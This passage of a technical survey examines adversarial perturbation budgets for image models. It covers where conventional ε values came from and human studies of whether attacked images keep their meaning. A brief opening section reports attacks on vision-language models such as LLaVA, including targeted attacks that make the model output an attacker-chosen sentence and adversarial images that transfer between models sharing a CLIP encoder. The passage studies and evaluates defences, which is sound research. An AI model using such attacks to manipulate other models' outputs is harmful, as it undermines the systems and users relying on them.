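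| TeCoA at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE preserves more of LLaVA's ordinary performance, as its objective would suggest, but an attack still removes more than half of it. TeCoA and FARE did much better against attacks with a narrower goal, making LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice. At 4/255, these attacks succeeded in all 150 trials with the original CLIP and in none with either encoder trained at that budget.

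Adversarial images also transfer between vision-language models that share an image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language models but the same CLIP encoder, and images made to disrupt OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. The same images did little harm when LLaVA used robust encoders.

Attack strength matters as much here as it does for classifiers. On OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder, an earlier attack reduced the caption score to 55.6 at ε = 4/255. A sequence of attacks that concentrated on the images not yet broken reduced it to 21.7, and took 40 minutes instead of five hours.

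Wang, Xie and colleagues extended adversarial training to the language model. They perturbed images to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word, and trained it to predict the right one. This made LLaVA with the ΔCLIP encoder more robust than the encoder alone did. When they trained LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder the same way, the model collapsed.

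## Which perturbation budgets are conventional, and where did they come from?

Researchers settled on most of the usual budgets between 2014 and 2020, partly by judging how altered images looked. No theory singles out 8/255 as the right budget, but they have mostly kept the usual values since then so that they can compare new results with old ones.

The table lists common budgets. In a transferred attack, an attacker makes the image using one model and submits it to another. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) runs its untargeted attacks at 16/255, the usual budget for transferred attacks.

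| Dataset or use | ε on the 0–1 scale | 8-bit levels | A source that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.0314 | 8 | *RobustBench* |
| ImageNet | 0.0157 | 4 | *RobustBench* |
| CLIP models | 0.0039 to 0.0157 | 1 to 4 | Cui and colleagues |
| Attacks transferred between models | 0.0627 | 16 | *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* |
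| Label-free encoder tests | 0.05 and 0.10 | 12.75 and 25.5 | Petrov and Kwiatkowska |
| DINOv2 | 0.0118 to 0.0627 | 3 to 16 | Belousov and colleagues (3), Pulfer and colleagues (8), *LORE* (8 and 16) |

The CIFAR and ImageNet values haven't changed in recent work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used 4/255 on ImageNet in 2026. Cui and colleagues, also in 2026, tested CLIP at the same 1/255 to 4/255 as earlier papers. DINOv2 has no conventional budget yet, and the three papers in the last row, all from 2025 and 2026, use budgets that differ by up to a factor of five.

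### The early values

Goodfellow and colleagues used a different budget for each dataset in 2014, and none of the three is standard today.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a budget of 0.007 on ImageNet, which it describes as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion to real numbers. One 8-bit level is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the converted scale was probably about twice as wide, for example from −1 to 1. On MNIST the paper used 0.25, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. On CIFAR-10 it used 0.1, but on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget was a fifth of a standard deviation rather than 25.5 levels. If raw CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and the preprocessing only rescaled them, this corresponds to roughly 13 levels.

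The limit of 16 levels dates from 2016, when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They measured ε in whole levels on the 0–255 scale and tried budgets from 2 to 128, then kept to 16 or less for the rest of the paper. Their reasons were that people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and that attacks within that limit already fool the network on many images. The first reason is a judgement about how the pictures look, and they cite no experiment for it.

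Google Brain then used the number in a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning entry in both attack tracks, the organisers set a budget between 4 and 16 for each attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were among the organisers, so they probably took the upper limit from their own paper. A follow-up contest kept the range, and *CAAD 2018* (2018) explains that the limit was meant to make the changes imperceptible. By 2019 the upper limit had become a convention, and *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* called 16/255 simply the "competition distortion bound".

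Entrants in the contests learned the budget only when their program ran, so they couldn't tune an attack or a defence to a single value. Most benchmarks now announce one ε in advance instead.

### How 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255 became standard

Mądry and colleagues introduced 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels for CIFAR-10 as a pair in 2017. They wanted the permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity", but the main text of their paper gives no other reason for choosing 0.3 over the earlier 0.25, or 8 levels over 4 or 16. The ink-or-no-ink argument doesn't explain the choice of 0.3 either, because if every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 would undo any change smaller than 0.5.

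These budgets spread as researchers reused the same trained models. Mądry and colleagues published their models and challenged other researchers to break them. *RobustBench* notes that testing new ℓ∞ attacks on these models and on TRADES became common practice. A fair attack on a network trained at 8/255 has to stay within 8/255, so each new attack paper repeated that budget, and anyone proposing a defence needed results at the same value for comparison.

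In 2020, *RobustBench* set its leaderboard budgets at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. It uses thresholds "established in the literature" and says that earlier researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. This account is not quite accurate for CIFAR-10, because Mądry and colleagues argued from similarity in general rather than from a check on labels.

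The origin of 4/255 is less clear. It was the lowest budget in the 2017 contest, but *RobustBench* doesn't give that as its reason for using it. Difficulty may have been a factor, since a small ResNet-18 with adversarial training has only 25.31% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. A test at 8/255 might have left too little accuracy to rank the early models.

*RobustBench* explains that 4/255 applies to every ImageNet model regardless of input size because each pixel value has its own limit, which need not depend on how many values there are. A larger input still helps the attacker, who can change 442,368 values in a 384 × 384 image, compared with 150,528 in a 224 × 224 image. *RobustBench* treats input size as a design choice, like the architecture.

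### How large can ε be?

At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. (For an 8-bit image with both pure black and pure white pixels, this takes a budget of 128/255, or about 0.502.) A classifier gives that grey image one label, so it fails on every image from the other classes. Its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of test images with that label, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

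When ε is at least 0.5, an attack can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy above chance means that the attack was too weak. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 but tested only FGSM. FGSM moves every value as far as it can, so at ε = 0.7 it either raises a black pixel to 0.7 or leaves it at 0. It doesn't reach the grey image, which requires changing each value by at most 0.5.

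Smaller budgets reduce the contrast between black and white without removing it. The attacker can bring a black pixel and a white one 2ε closer together, so a budget of 0.3 shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.4, while 8/255 shrinks it only to 0.94. But 8/255 is enough to erase some of the faint detail in photographs, because the attacker can flatten any patch in which each colour varies by no more than 16 levels. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

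Pairs of images with different labels set a stricter limit on ε. If the two images in a pair are within 2ε of each other, their ε-balls overlap and no classifier can be robust on both.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close such pairs come. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last two columns are calculated, with 8/255 for SVHN and 4/255 for Restricted ImageNet:

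| Dataset | Closest pair, both training images | Closest pair, test and training image | 2ε at the conventional budget | ε at which the first two training balls meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.600 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.031 | 23/255 |

All the conventional budgets are less than half the smallest distance between images with different labels, and the margin is smallest for MNIST and SVHN. Yang and colleagues used smaller budgets than the conventional ones in two cases, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, so the conventions aren't universal. They also removed a handful of images before making the comparison. SVHN, for example, contains the same picture twice with different labels, and no classifier can get both copies right even at ε = 0.

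Some larger budgets make the ε-balls around the closest pair of differently labelled images overlap. This happens at 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.10 on Restricted ImageNet. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 0.10, but on other photographs and without labels. If only a few pairs overlap, the best possible accuracy falls only slightly.

If no balls overlap, a perfectly robust classifier exists in principle. Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing one that picks the class with the member nearest to the image. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move an image at most 0.031 from its own class, which leaves it at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still picks the right class. They conclude that robust models lose clean accuracy because of current training methods, and that this loss isn't inevitable.

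The construction, however, needs every member of each class in advance, including the test images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts that classes are separated by several times the usual budgets, but points out that an image can be far from other classes and still further from the rest of its own. The nearest training image to a new photograph of a cat may therefore be of a dog. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new data, but the distances do show that robustness at the usual budgets isn't impossible.

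Class distances also don't determine which ε is best for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), which studies random corruptions instead of attacks, predicted that accuracy would peak when the training budget matched the limit set by class separation. The best training budget was about twice that limit on simple two-dimensional data and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

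### How accuracy changes with ε

Kurakin and colleagues plotted the accuracy of Inception v3, which had no adversarial training, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest budget they tried. Accuracy stayed about the same up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an FGSM error rate of 63–69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32.

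The flat stretch is a fault of the attack. The true robust accuracy is probably much lower at 32 than at 2, but FGSM skips nearby images when the budget is bigger. Attacks that took small steps did better. One of them targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability and fooled the network on most images at a fairly small ε.

Adversarial training changes how accuracy falls as ε grows. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with PGD at many budgets and found that the networks were at least as accurate below the training budget as at it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% at the training budget of 8/255. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. No classifier could have stayed accurate much further, because the ε-balls around the closest digits of different classes meet at about 0.37, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same grey.

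*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three authors as the 2016 paper on printed images, reports instead that an ImageNet network trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε. It recommends drawing a new budget between 0 and 16 levels at random for each training image, with small budgets more likely than large ones. The results probably differ because one-step attacks change nearly every pixel value by exactly ε and PGD doesn't.

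Methods that perform similarly at one budget can differ widely at another. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, RoCL with an adversarially trained probe was almost level with TRADES at 8/255 but seven points behind at 16/255. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for a plot of accuracy against ε, extended until the attack succeeds on every image. The plot also helps detect a faulty attack, because accuracy under such an attack may rise with the budget, as SwARo's did in ℓ2 balls, or stay above chance at a very large ε.

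### Do contrastive papers use the same budgets?

Papers that use contrastive losses to train robust classifiers mostly adopt the supervised budgets. Kim et al., Jiang et al. and Yu et al. all report CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the supervised value. Ho and Vasconcelos, who wanted better representations rather than robust classifiers, used 0.03, which is nearly the same. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested encoders with budgets about three and six times the ImageNet convention, while work on CLIP uses budgets at or below that convention.

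Attackers with the same ε can change each pixel by the same amount, but their losses may be on different scales. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of log 10, or 2.3, while a SimCLR anchor that is equally similar to its positive and its 8,190 negatives has a loss of log 8,191, or 9.0. A loss of 2.5 is therefore worse than uniform guessing for the classifier, but for SimCLR it means that the positive gets 8% of the softmax probability, about 670 times its share under uniform guessing.

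The class-label and contrastive losses also peak at different images in the ε-ball, and contrastive attacks often centre the ball on an augmented view. A researcher can compare the two methods fairly after training by attacking both classifiers with the same label-based attack, at the same ε, on the same stored images.

### What to report with ε

A budget on its own doesn't determine a result. At 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network loses about four points of accuracy when the attacker takes more PGD steps and adds restarts. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify the bound and to describe every setting of the attack. For an ℓ∞ result, a reader needs at least the following:

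- The pixel scale, and the input size at which the attack runs. "ε = 8" and "ε = 0.031" are almost the same budget on different scales.
- The training budget as well as the test budget. Under attack at 4/255 on ImageNet, Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA encoder was seven points less accurate if they had trained it at 2/255 instead of 4/255.
- The step size and the number of steps. Multiplied together, they give the furthest that any value can travel. Seven steps of 2 levels cover 14, so a value that starts at one edge of an 8/255 ball can't reach the other edge, 16 levels away. Twenty steps can cover 40. With steps of one level at 8/255, attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, and doubling the number of steps is a simple check that they have.
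- The starting point and the number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the change an attack needs by 10%, and that ten or more starts have worked well.
- The loss, and whether the attack was targeted.
- Clean accuracy, and the number of test images. *RobustBench* repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and robust accuracy varied by less than 0.02 points. The choice of images matters far more. At an accuracy of about 45%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 5,000.

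### Applying ε on the wrong scale

For most networks, the software first *normalises* pixel values between 0 and 1 by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division makes every difference four times as large, so a change of 8/255 (about 0.0314) becomes about 0.1255. An attack that works on normalised values needs this larger number as its ε.

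| Values the attack changes | ε in the code | Real budget, 8-bit levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 8 |
| Normalised values | 0.1255 | 8 |
| Normalised values | 8/255 | 2 |
| Pixel values, 0 to 1 | 0.1255 | 32 |

The error in the third row is easy to make and makes the defence look stronger than it is. The researcher reports accuracy at 8/255 but has measured it at 2/255, where a network like Mądry and colleagues' could score anywhere between 45.8% and 87.3%. In the fourth row, the attack uses four times the stated budget, which can make a sound defence look broken.

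The step size and clipping range also need converting to the normalised scale. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, normalised values run from −2 for black to 2 for white. Code that clips them to the range from 0 to 1 turns every pixel darker than mid-grey into mid-grey, a change of up to 0.5 on the original scale. Many datasets also have a different standard deviation for each colour. If red has 0.24 and blue 0.26, a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.131 for red and 0.121 for blue, so a single ε on the normalised scale can't be right for both.

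The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. The attack then works on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the gradient passes through the normalisation automatically. The researcher can save the attacked image as an 8-bit file, subtract the original and confirm that no value differs by more than 8.

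## Do the budgets match what people see and what attackers do?

Testing a model inside the ε-ball relies on two assumptions that are partly wrong: that every image in the ball still shows what the original shows, and that the ball contains the images a real attacker would use. At the MNIST budget of 0.3, people can turn some digits into other digits, and attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 make about 7% of the test images unrecognisable or misleading. Shifting a picture by one pixel usually takes it far outside the ball, although hardly anyone would notice the change.

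### Digits that change class within the budget

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to an image that alter its true class but not the model's answer. The usual robustness test misses these errors because it still compares the answer with the original label.

Their program took an MNIST digit, found the closest image of another class (allowing small rotations and shifts), and used it to alter the digit by the full budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label:

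| How the digit was altered | Changed at ε = 0.3 | Changed at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

The jump from 26% to 88% makes sense. At ε = 0.3, an attack can fade a white stroke only to 0.7 and brighten a new stroke on black only to 0.3, so the old digit still stands out. At ε = 0.4, the two values are 0.6 and 0.4, which are much harder to tell apart.

At the standard budget of 0.3, the figure is roughly a quarter of digits. This is compatible with the fact that balls of that radius around MNIST digits with different labels don't overlap, because the distances between classes are measured only between digits in the dataset, which doesn't include the altered digits.

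Adversarial training makes this problem worse. On the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network matched them 0% of the time. The sample is small, but the pattern also held across networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at different budgets, with larger budgets leading to fewer matches. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but the networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

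Even a mathematical proof of robustness doesn't ensure that a model agrees with people, because the proof assumes that an altered image keeps its original label. One defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by program at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the label people chose 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

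Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes. For photographs, they cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, also an ImageNet class.

### People and CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and saved the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. Three people sorted these images into the ten classes, rated their confidence as high or low, and then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

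The people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they were also right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises robust accuracy to 79.49% for the network and to an estimated 96.46% for people.

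These figures are rough because all three judges belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The paper reports that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, the judges also misclassified about one in nine of the clean versions.

The paper also estimates how far robust accuracy could rise with more computation. It models the loss as

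L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs, along with a correction for the quality of the computer-generated training images. The networks had between 6 and 316 million weights, and trained on between 5 and 100 million images. With perfect training images, the fitted formula puts the limit of robust accuracy at about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

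The agreement between the two estimates is striking, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The extrapolation covers about a hundred million times the computation of all the experiments combined, and every network came from one family of architectures. Whether or not the extrapolation holds, there is room to improve, since the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy.

Invalid images matter more as networks become more robust. Noise-like changes are enough to fool a fragile network, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often. Similarly, Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that attacks on their fine-tuned encoders left features of the target animal in the picture.

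Two images in the same ball can also look very different to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with two versions of PGD at ε = 0.1. One version also raised the image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a standard score of how alike two images look, and the other lowered it. Ninety-nine people, in three groups, labelled the images. Their accuracy was 91% on unaltered images, 79% on the high-similarity attacks and 36% on the low-similarity ones.

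That budget is about three times the usual 8/255. The result shows how much images in one ball can differ, but Bartoldson's study is better evidence about the usual budget.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Moving the camera slightly can shift a picture by one pixel. If the picture has a sharp edge between black and white, the shift turns some pixels from white to black, which is a much larger change than even a budget of 0.3 allows.

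Sharif and colleagues measured two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images and found ℓ∞ distances of at least 0.87 from the originals. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that no image in the whole CIFAR-10 test set stayed within the permitted distance of its original after a small change of scale, angle and position.

Such changes also fool classifiers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30°) and shift (up to about 10% of the image's width) on each test image, and counted the attack as successful if any combination fooled the network. The attacker needs only the model's answers, not its gradients. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

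Not all of these attacks are subtle, since a 30° rotation is easy to see, but the pictures still show the same things. Engstrom and colleagues also report that robustness to pixel changes doesn't make a model robust to rotations and shifts, and that combining the two kinds of attack lowers accuracy further.

Images can look quite realistic to people even after large changes. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), 93 online workers saw an original and a subtly warped copy side by side for two seconds, and chose the warped copy as the more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean the two looked equally realistic. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports 47.6% for changes of colour and 43.3% for changes of texture. However, the workers were judging realism, and a noticeable change, such as a different colour of car, can still look realistic.

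### Several norms at once

Letting the attacker choose between several balls can enlarge the threat model. Maini and colleagues count an image as robust only if it survives attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. Their ℓ∞-trained networks reach only 3.7% accuracy on MNIST and 15.6% on CIFAR-10 by this test.

"Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models" compares three ways of training against all three balls. The first runs a separate attack in each ball and trains on the most damaging result. The second trains on all three results. The third, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that tries one move for each norm at every step and keeps whichever raises the loss most.

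| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ only | MNIST, all three | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ only | CIFAR-10, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 90.3% | 3.7% | 50.7% | 15.6% |
| Worst of three attacks | 51.0% | 42.1% | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 65.2% | 34.9% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, MSD triples the accuracy under all three attacks and lowers accuracy in the ℓ∞ ball by less than three points. On MNIST, it lowers accuracy in the ℓ∞ ball by almost 28 points.

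Combining the balls still leaves out rotated and shifted images. The two that Sharif measured were at least 15.83 from their originals in ℓ2 distance, over 30 times the ℓ2 radius in these CIFAR-10 tests. The combined set also contains every image in the ℓ∞ ball, including any that have changed class. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, easily defined type of change is probably insufficient.

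### Distances that try to match human sight

Another option is to replace ℓ∞ with a distance closer to human judgement, such as SSIM. Sharif and colleagues found both kinds of mistake with SSIM too. A slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 out of 1 against the original. A portrait in which they swapped one actor's face for another's scored 0.95, higher than the same portrait with some random noise (0.87).

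*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested how people perceive small changes to images and advises against using pixel norms, SSIM or the internal features of neural networks to define such changes. It also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

If a neural network computes the distance, an attacker can fool that network too. Adversarially trained encoders partly address this, and in the 2025 work on robust CLIP models, their similarity scores matched human judgements better. But FARE, the training method in that work, uses an ε-ball, so the learned distance still depends on ℓ∞ distance.

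A perfect distance may be too hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify every image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. An imperfect distance could still be better than ℓ∞.

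Researchers can also ask people what they see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements instead of a norm when searching for an attack, and *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a 13-minute online study to check whether people notice an attack. This works for testing a few hundred images, but adversarial training needs new attacks on every batch, far more than people could judge.

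### What real attackers need

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether attackers need subtle changes at all. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a boxing match illegally, to viewers who don't mind odd cropping |
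| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Sending spam as an image |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The ε-ball is closest to the first row. Papers often motivate the ε-ball with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is easier to knock the sign over or cover it with a bag.

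Sharif and colleagues take the opposite view, that adversarial examples are dangerous because people don't recognise them. A guard who spots a disguise, for example, can stop the person wearing it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different picture.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from ignoring the ε limit by attacking Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit intact but cut the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also made the network misclassify it, typically after six tries.

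The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on clean images.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argues that an error an attacker can produce reliably is worse than one that occurs by chance, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. Mądry's robust CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack. If ordinary training gives 95.2% and 0%, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 15% of its inputs are attacks.

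### The case for keeping the ball

The ball is easier to work with than the alternatives. Anyone can check whether an image is inside it by subtracting the original, and every image in it inherits the original's label. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that the solutions would carry over to harder problems.

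Robustness inside the ball is also a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make any change that keeps the content can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against that attacker. This argument holds only when the altered image keeps its class, but even after removing the 727 invalid images, Bartoldson's network misclassified 1,902 of the remaining 9,273, or about one in five.

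Passing the ε-ball test is much weaker evidence about a model's robustness than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues write that the best defences more or less optimise for the test itself and don't seem to help against other kinds of attack. Results for attacks that use rotations or other norms support this.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for simple, measurable objectives, and the ε-ball's main strength is that it provides one. Zhao (2026) cautions that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that doesn't follow from the ways images vary naturally. These views are compatible, since a test can be useful for comparing defences without describing any real danger.

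As a compromise, Bartoldson and colleagues suggest keeping the ε-ball and removing the images that attacks can make invalid. But they identified those images by attacking one particular network. An attack on a different network would produce different images, and people would have to judge those too.

### "Same meaning" without a label

With class labels, we can ask people whether an altered photograph still shows a dog. A contrastive loss treats each image as its own class, so there is no label to ask about. We have to assume that every image in B(x, ε) still shows everything in x that matters for whatever task the encoder is later used for.

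This is a stronger assumption. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. Suppose one task is to tell dogs from trucks and another also asks for the breed. Any change that turns a dog into a truck changes the answer to both tasks, but a change of breed affects only the second. So

ε*(x) for the detailed task ≤ ε*(x) for the simple task

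and a budget that is safe for "dog" may be too large for "spaniel". An encoder meant for every possible task would have to meet the strictest of these limits.

For example, a photograph of a dog might have a faint watermark 10 levels brighter than its surroundings. At 8/255, an attacker can remove the watermark by lowering it 5 levels and raising the surroundings by 5. The class is still "dog", so a dog classifier should ignore the change. But if removing the watermark moves the encoder's vector, it brings a contrastive attack closer to its goal, and training against the attack makes the encoder less sensitive to watermarks. The encoder would then be less useful to someone who later wants to detect stolen photographs.

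SimCLR, however, already treats heavy cropping and recolouring as harmless, and these change pixel values by far more than 8/255. By that standard, requiring a model to tolerate changes within the ε-ball adds little. But the researcher chooses the crops and recolourings, and they can be wrong for a given task. For example, recolouring is harmless when the task is recognising dogs, but it can remove the colour needed to judge whether fruit is ripe.

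None of the human studies above tested the label-free assumption. A study could show participants an original image and an altered copy and ask whether anything important had changed, but the participants would first need to know what the images were for.
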